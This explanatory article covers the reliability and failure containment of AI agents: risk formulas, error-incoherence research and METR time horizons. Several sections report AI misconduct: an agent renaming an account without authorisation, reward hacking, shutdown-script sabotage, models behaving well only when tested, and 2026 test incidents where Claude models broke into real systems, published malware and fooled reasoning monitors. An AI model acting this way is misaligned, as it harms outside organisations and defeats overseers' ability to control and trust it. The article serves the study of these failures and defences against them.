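# Reliability and failure containment of advanced AI systems in high-stakes use

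## What reliability and containment mean for an AI system

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it does its intended job, without unacceptable side effects, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Containment means limiting how far the effects of a failure spread and how long they last. Both ideas come from older fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where designers assume that some parts will fail and design the rest to limit the damage. They matter more for AI now that companies let AI models act as well as answer questions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. In that case, a customer had to read the answer and act on it, but a model with access to the airline's payment system could have issued or refused a refund itself.

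### Agents and the systems around them

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools that act on other systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model receives the task and a list of tools, then writes a request, for instance to look up an order. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and schedules checks.

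A company therefore deploys much more than a model. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber-security agencies include external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows among the parts of such a system, along with its privileges, meaning the actions that other software will accept from it. In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, regardless of who asks.

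The system boundary should also include human supervisors. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The resulting repair is wrong, although each component, taken alone, appears to have worked.

Bug records also suggest that faults often arise where components connect. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 open-source projects for building and running agents. The most common causes were mismatches between the data format one component supplied and the one another required (28.0%), and changes in outside software that a project depended on (21.9%). Developers file bug reports mainly about code, so the sample probably undercounts bad judgement by the model itself.

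### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish a breakdown from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual vocabulary. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it causes a failure, for example when new data overwrites it. A component's failure is also a fault for the larger system that contains it and for any other system that receives its output.

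Wang and colleagues analyse a log that contains the whole chain. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It sent its question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

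The fault was the agent's choice to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. This led to two errors: a false name in a shared system, and a false assumption in the agent's working state that Alex Turner had received the question. The two failures were that the server did not start and that the agent renamed an account, which the task did not authorise. The renaming would have been a failure even if the server had started.

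Errors of this sort are hard to find by conventional means. An integrity check can confirm that a database record has not been corrupted, but it would have passed the agent's assumption about Alex Turner, which was wrong without being corrupted. Errors can also be present long before they cause a visible problem. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share the work. They located the fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared later, after a median of another 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation had contradicted the error before the failure. An AI model annotated the runs, so the percentages are best treated as rough, but they suggest there is often time to catch an error before it becomes a failure.

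### What a reliability claim has to state

A figure such as "99% reliable" means little on its own. Pan and colleagues require a reliability claim to include a definition of failure, an operational envelope and evidence. For an agent that handles a retailer's refunds, the definition of failure would cover paying the wrong amount or the wrong person. It would also cover unacceptable conduct while making a correct payment, such as opening another customer's records. The operational envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds. For this agent, it might be limited to refunds in two currencies, made through one version of the payment software while a supervisor is on duty.

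The evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident records afterwards. If the retailer changes the model, its instructions or the payment software, the earlier results apply only to the earlier version, and someone has to test the affected parts again.

Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. This seems right for the occasional hard case. But a system that referred every case would never fail by this standard, so a usable definition also needs a limit on referrals.

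Their worked case concerns self-driving cars. The intended function was autonomous driving on California's public roads under the state's testing rules, the envelope covered December 2017 through November 2019, and the failure was a disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode. Waymo recorded more disengagements than Zoox, 224 to 58, but fewer per 1,000 miles, 0.083 to 0.593. Miles are the exposure, the amount of use against which failures are counted. The definition of failure matters just as much, because a car that does something dangerous while nobody takes over adds nothing to the count.

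Reliability is distinct from capability, which is what a system can do and is usually measured as the average success rate on a set of test tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average hides how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of their work, which consists of ten equally common kinds of task. One agent always fails at the same kind and succeeds at the rest, while the other fails one time in ten at every kind. The first agent's owner can give the failing kind to a person and rely on the agent for the other nine, but the second agent's owner has to check everything.

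Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics to capture such differences. They treat reliability as independent of capability, so a modest system can be highly reliable within its operating range and a highly capable one can be unreliable. The two may still improve together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that AI systems generally became more reliable over the preceding year but still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks.

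### Frequency and severity

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Both Rabanser and colleagues and Pan and colleagues express this with a simple formula, which the former trace to work by Kaplan and Garrick in 1981:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The first term is the probability that the system violates one of its constraints. The second is the expected severity of a violation, which is the average harm when one occurs.

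Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 refunds a day with 99% success, and every failure counts as a violation. It fails ten times a day. On Monday, all ten failures are rejected forms, which a clerk resubmits at an assumed cost of $5 each. On Tuesday, nine are rejected forms and one is a wrong payment of $100,000.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 99% |
| Total cost of failures | $50 | $100,045 |
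| Average severity of a failure | $5 | $10,004.50 |
| Cost per refund handled | $0.05 | $100.05 |

A manager who watches only the success rate sees no difference between the two days, though the second cost about 2,000 times as much. Pan and colleagues consider it common for agents to show this pattern, in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. If the wrong payment happens on average once in 100 days, it is one failure in a thousand and causes about 95% of the total loss, yet a thirty-day trial would miss it about three times in four.

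Because the formula gives an average, it cannot distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any worsening of it as a violation of a hard constraint. However, their severity scale is coarse. It weights a serious violation (1.0) only four times as heavily as a minor one (0.25), whereas the loss from the wrong payment is 20,000 times the loss from a rejected form.

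### Prevention, detection, containment and recovery

*Prevention* keeps faults out of a system, which lowers the first term of the formula. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish it from fault tolerance, which aims to avoid service failures despite faults. Tolerance requires *detection*, which means noticing that an error or a component failure has occurred. *Containment* then limits how far the effects spread, and *recovery* returns the system and its surroundings to a good state.

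For the refund agent, prevention might be clearer instructions about currencies, and detection might be an hourly comparison of payments with the original orders. Containment would be a $500 limit on any payment that no person has approved, and recovery would mean getting the money back from the recipient's bank. The limit cuts the largest possible loss from a single unapproved payment from $100,000 to $500, which reduces the severity of errors without making the agent more accurate. Stopping the agent soon after its first wrong payment is also containment, because an agent that keeps running can make a second.

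The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend versioning and rollback, which return an agent to behaviour known to be good but may not undo what the agent has already done. In the Alex Turner case, for example, resetting the agent would not have restored the account's old name. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs.

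### What makes a deployment high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes when a failure can do great harm before anyone can stop or reverse it. The most obvious reason is that some effects are irreversible, such as the deletion of a database that has no backup. Another is that harm can build up quickly. If the refund agent misreads a currency field in every case, it makes about 40 wrong payments an hour at 1,000 refunds a day, and about 4,000 an hour at 100,000 a day. The six agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. Bengio and colleagues say that agents' failures can cause more harm than those of systems that only produce text for people to review, because people have fewer chances to intervene.

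Harm also grows with the number of people and systems that depend on the agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases, and other agents begin to rely on its outputs over time. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the agent's permissions and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

Bengio and colleagues sort the relevant features of a deployment into the criticality of the processes it touches, its access to resources and channels, and its permissions to take particular actions. They list these for the extreme case of AI systems that escape human control, but the same features affect how much damage a simple error, such as a misplaced decimal point, can do. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they also observe that agents already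 operate beyond those limits, increasingly across critical infrastructure and defence.

### Malfunction and misaligned behaviour

Failures also differ in origin. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define a mistake as harm that an AI system causes without knowing that its outputs would do so. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. This is what people usually mean by a malfunction. They define misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They use "know" broadly, to include biases absorbed in training, and accept that a single incident can have several kinds of cause. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment without reference to knowledge, as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict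 with the intentions of developers, users or society. Some incidents will therefore count as misalignment under one definition and as mistakes under the other.

The wrong payment of $100,000 could result from a misplaced decimal point, or from training that rewarded closed cases so strongly that the agent pays a claim its own records mark as unauthorised, just to close the case. A $500 limit would block either payment at the first attempt. An agent that misplaced a decimal point has no reason to work around the limit, but one trying to close the case might then split the claim into 200 payments of $500. Researchers disagree about which kind of cause will produce most of the serious failures.

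## Will serious failures be accidents or the pursuit of wrong goals?

Much of the concern about advanced AI is about a very capable system that consistently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Some people instead expect serious failures to look more like industrial accidents, in which a system does something harmful that serves no particular goal. The difference matters in practice because a second attempt will often correct a random error, but a system with a wrong goal will probably make the same choice again.

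### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed the rival view in a 2023 post, *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*. The usual argument for catastrophe assumes that a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent", directing all its behaviour at one well-defined goal. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that humans are highly intelligent yet have shifting goals and often sabotage themselves, and hypothesised that agents generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

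Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a small survey of scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fits one consistent set of goals. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

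The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so it is unclear what the coherence ranking measured. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that people may find an intelligent entity's aims harder to understand and mistake them for confusion, which would also explain the result. An incoherent agent can still be effective. In the post's rough formula, effective capability is total capability multiplied by the fraction that the agent applies coherently. An agent with three times the total capability of another and half its coherence would be 1.5 times as effective.

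### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with a measurement. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors.) They ran a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. *Variance* is the scatter of the individual results around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

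error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two agents each fail 20% of the time, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The first always fails at the same fifth of its tasks and succeeds at the rest. Its score on a given task never changes, so its variance is zero. The second has a 20% chance of failing at each task. Its average score on each task is 0.8, which gives a squared bias of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

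| | Always fails the same tasks | Fails any task at random |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% |
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

With this pass/fail scoring, a task that the agent fails with probability p adds p² to the squared bias and p(1 − p) to the variance, so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A very good agent can therefore have a high error-incoherence. If the second agent improves until it fails only 2% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.98. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher error-incoherence. They applied the pass/fail formula to individual software tests, and for multiple-choice questions they mainly used a related formula based on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers.

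### What the study found

The researchers tested leading models from the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They gave the models difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. They collected at least 30 attempts at each.

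Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer before answering or agents took more actions. This held in every setting. Difficulty could explain it, because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts above the median length had much higher error-incoherence than those below it, although their accuracy was similar.

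That comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. For a given question, a short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can reach any of them. This difference would come from the question rather than the model. Also, when the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets to allow more thinking, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may be as much a sign that a model is having difficulty as a cause of that difficulty.

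As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both sets of questions.

Model size had its clearest effect in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up more of the remaining error. They conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

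*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on an online forum, argues that the paper's small models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. The objection seems right. All the training data demonstrated one correct objective, so the experiment tells us little about whether a model would adopt a different one if its training allowed for it.

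Hägele and colleagues also averaged several answers from o4-mini to each science question. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. For the second agent in the table, averaging four results would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But an agent that has sent a payment or deleted a file usually cannot start over, so the researchers consider averaging impractical for many real-world tasks.

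### Do newer models fail at random?

Later studies did not repeat these measurements, but they show how often newer agents fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded in every run on 77 tasks and in none on 28. Since it succeeded in 68% of runs overall, those 28 tasks account for about 58% of its failed runs. Its pass/fail error-incoherence is at most about a quarter. The runs averaged 61 steps, so long tasks do not always produce mostly random failures.

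*ScienceIDE* (2026), which tested agents on scientific software, found more variation. In 28% of the combinations of model and task, the first three valid attempts included both a success and a failure. OpenAI's Astra had such mixed results on 8 of 85 tasks, and Google's Gemini on 33. In both studies, an agent may always fail a task because the task is too hard for it, so consistent failure is not in itself evidence of a wrong goal.

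In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion about size. They argue that a perfectly coherent model can vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. For example, Hägele and colleagues show that Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. A model with no preference might do the same.

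To exclude these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, and a second model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones, averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier study's raw data and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend.

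Their test involved no tools or long tasks, and they designed it to flag only glaring contradictions. It therefore does little to weaken the finding about length, though it does weaken the claim that larger models are less coherent. However, the finding about length comes from models that are now more than a year old.

### From error-incoherence to risk

In a blog post accompanying their paper, Hägele and colleagues treat their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

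Critics object that a ratio doesn't measure how much harm failures cause. For the refund agent in the previous section, one wrong payment among a thousand failures caused about 95% of the loss. If the agent makes this payment every time it meets one rare type of fraudulent claim, and its other failures are random, its error-incoherence is about 0.99, even though the consistent failure causes nearly all the loss.

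Sohl-Dickstein replies that high error-incoherence would still be much better, because a model's unwanted goals would then differ between copies and over time. This is reasonable for harms that need a long plan or many cooperating copies, but less reassuring where a single action can do the damage.

Another dispute concerns models that hide their aims. According to the forum critique, the study assumes that models don't do this. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want, and would therefore count as biased. The study's definition of bias does cover that case, but its measurements might miss it. If a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, it would show no bias during the test and its remaining errors would be ordinary slips, so it would look harmless and somewhat incoherent until it had an opportunity to act on its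 hidden aims.

High error-incoherence can also reflect a mix of failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read hours earlier, never look for the information that would have revealed a danger, or have all the relevant facts in view and weigh them badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help with the first failure, but probably not with the other two.

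Hägele and colleagues note limits to the inference. Bias and variance can be measured only where there is a known correct result, which excludes most questions about hidden or open-ended goals. They also divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that where it is not, it will come to dominate the error as models become more capable. Their results are therefore a reason to pay attention to badly chosen training objectives and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the intended work.

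In a reply beneath the critique, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. He apologised for parts of the blog post, which the team had written hastily and has since revised, but defended the paper. The study supports a fairly narrow claim, that when these models failed at long tasks with known answers, their failures varied more from run to run. It gives little evidence about which kind of failure will do the most harm.

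### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also play down the danger that AI will coherently pursue wrong goals, but they argue from the history of technology rather than from measurements of model error. Electricity and the internet changed society over decades because organisations needed time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, and they expect people to remain in control of it.

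Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies generally give a system important work only after it has performed reliably at less important work, so a system that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it the power to cause a catastrophe. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few developers, partly because those developers would become single points of failure.

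The recommendation is attractive because it does not depend on settling the dispute about causes. A payment limit or a tested backup is useful whether a failure is accidental or deliberate. The prediction is less secure because it assumes that early failures will be visible and that companies will respond to them. The six cyber-security agencies cited in the previous section found that organisations already use agents for more than the low-risk tasks the agencies recommend. Also, if a model behaves well in minor tasks only because it predicts that they will be checked, its good record is little evidence of how it will behave in more important ones.

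### The case for continued concern

People who still worry that AI systems will coherently pursue wrong goals point out that AI companies are trying to build agents that can carry out long projects. Agents need to keep to a goal to be useful for such projects, so commercial pressure favours coherence. Sohl-Dickstein replies that training agents for long projects lowers the overall error rate, and that the open question is what kind of error remains. But if training steadily removes random errors while rewarding the wrong thing, most of the remaining error will be bias.

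Models have pursued wrong goals in experiments on reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to. Anthropic has also published case studies of agents that act on their own motivations against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker.

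Such evidence warrants caution. Graham and colleagues recount an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of problems. This looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that the behaviour largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

Graham and colleagues also tested models that researchers had deliberately misaligned by training them on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. These models contradicted themselves much more than ordinary ones. One model, asked 20 times who it was, gave five incompatible identities. Such models may therefore be poor stand-ins for a system that coherently pursues a wrong goal. The inconsistency may come from the narrow training, since mixing in ordinary data restored normal consistency in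 two models trained on politically slanted economics answers.

Anthropic's judgement of a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, falls between the two positions. In a risk report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

### The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how this can happen outside a simulation. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find hidden information in a fictional company's systems. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment online. The mistake followed what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.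 Over runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and described them as closer to operational failures. The models appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributed their behavior to two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

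In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that examine new software, but one of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

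Anthropic's researchers tested whether this was an honest misunderstanding. They showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from points shortly before the harm, adding signs that the internet was real. At one of these points, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. A model that was merely mistaken should have behaved differently once it recognised the mistake. This model abandoned its original route only when the researchers stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do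 the same thing.

The other cases were different. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. The model went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which makes this case look more like a mistake. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped once it discovered the error. But when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

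Whether these incidents count as misalignment depends partly on which definition from the previous section applies. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it depends on what the system knew, and the evidence about what Mythos 5 knew is mixed. Bengio and colleagues' broader definition covers the conduct whatever the system knew. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight, so the conduct does not match the classic picture of a system with a secret plan.

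It was not random either. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times with each of several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. If the scenario is treated as a single pass/fail task, that corresponds to an error-incoherence of 0.18. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33% of runs, which corresponds to 0.67. By this measure the newer model's failures are more "incoherent", although they are the same kind of failure and only occur less often. The rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The models were also correct when they concluded that they were in a simulation.

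The configuration mistake and the models' conduct both contributed to the harm, since a working barrier would have kept the models offline and a more careful model would have stopped when it found itself online. Such a barrier is not always in place. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic notes a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

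Anthropic did not find a definite cause, but it suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between models. In a simulation of another company's incident, none of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to hack its rewards did so in 38% of runs. This fits Hägele and colleagues' warning about badly chosen training objectives better than their example of a distracted power-plant operator.

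### Matching the defence to the failure

Repetition reduces random failures. If the second agent in the table can safely try again, and a dependable check detects each failure, a second attempt cuts its failure rate from 20% to 4%. Voting among several answers works on the same principle. When an action is irreversible, the owner has to limit the possible damage instead, for example by setting a maximum payment, and check the action before it takes effect.

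Repeating a task does not help with the first agent, which fails at the same tasks every time. Its owner needs tests that cover every kind of task in the operational envelope, and can then correct the instructions or training, or give the failing tasks to a person. Such failures are easy to reproduce once a test has found them, but repeating trials will not reveal a failure that the tests do not cover. Anthropic had never run tests in a security exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, and its checks before release did not reveal conduct this serious.

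An agent that is pursuing its task too far is more likely to stop if it has recently been given clear limits. Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of which systems the exercise included. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its turns came in between. An operator should therefore repeat important limits before consequential actions rather than depend on an instruction from the start of a ten-hour task. Software outside the model also has to enforce the limits, because even the most recent reminder failed one time in ten. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

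An agent that conceals its aims, or persuades itself that its actions are harmless, needs a monitor that does not rely on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's own conclusion that the environment was a simulation. A separate classifier that checks each proposed action before it runs would have blocked that incident and the one involving Opus 4.7, but it mostly failed to stop the internal research model.

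## How small error rates add up over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail at most long tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to make one. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Then:

probability of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, it needs to get about 99.999% of steps right, or one mistake in 100,000 steps.

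The same arithmetic makes small improvements in per-step accuracy valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an agent can complete at an overall success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the per-step accuracy. At 99% per step, the overall success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, although the agent can now complete tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

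The formula suits tasks where an early mistake can invalidate all the work that depends on it, such as moving a company's accounts to new software. It doesn't apply when the refund agent handles 1,000 separate refunds with a 99% success rate. The agent gets about 990 right, because a mistake in one refund does not affect the others.

### How METR measures time horizons

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, therefore measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for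 cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is how steeply the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which P is 50% and 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon.

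A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. They would need longer than someone who already knew the code.

Most of these tasks are now too short to test the best models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

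Cheating makes the figures even less certain. Metavert reports that METR obtained three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The first figure is the relevant one for an owner who wants the intended job done, but METR does not consider any of the three robust.

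*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

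The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more useful for forecasting than for deciding whether to give an agent a three-hour job.

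Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's results to newer models and compared the resulting horizons with company data on real research work. The extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

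### From 50% to 99%

The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is of little direct use for high-stakes work. METR does not report a 99% horizon, the length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. For example, if software wrongly scored 2% of tasks as failures, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. Any 99% horizon is therefore an extrapolation from lower success rates.

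The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest way to extrapolate in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). His model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far, is always the same. (The minutes are those a person would need.) Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon T is the agent's half-life:

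probability of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 8.7 minutes.

The constant-hazard model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It fitted human performance less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the model would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

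In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds a shape parameter, k:

probability of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

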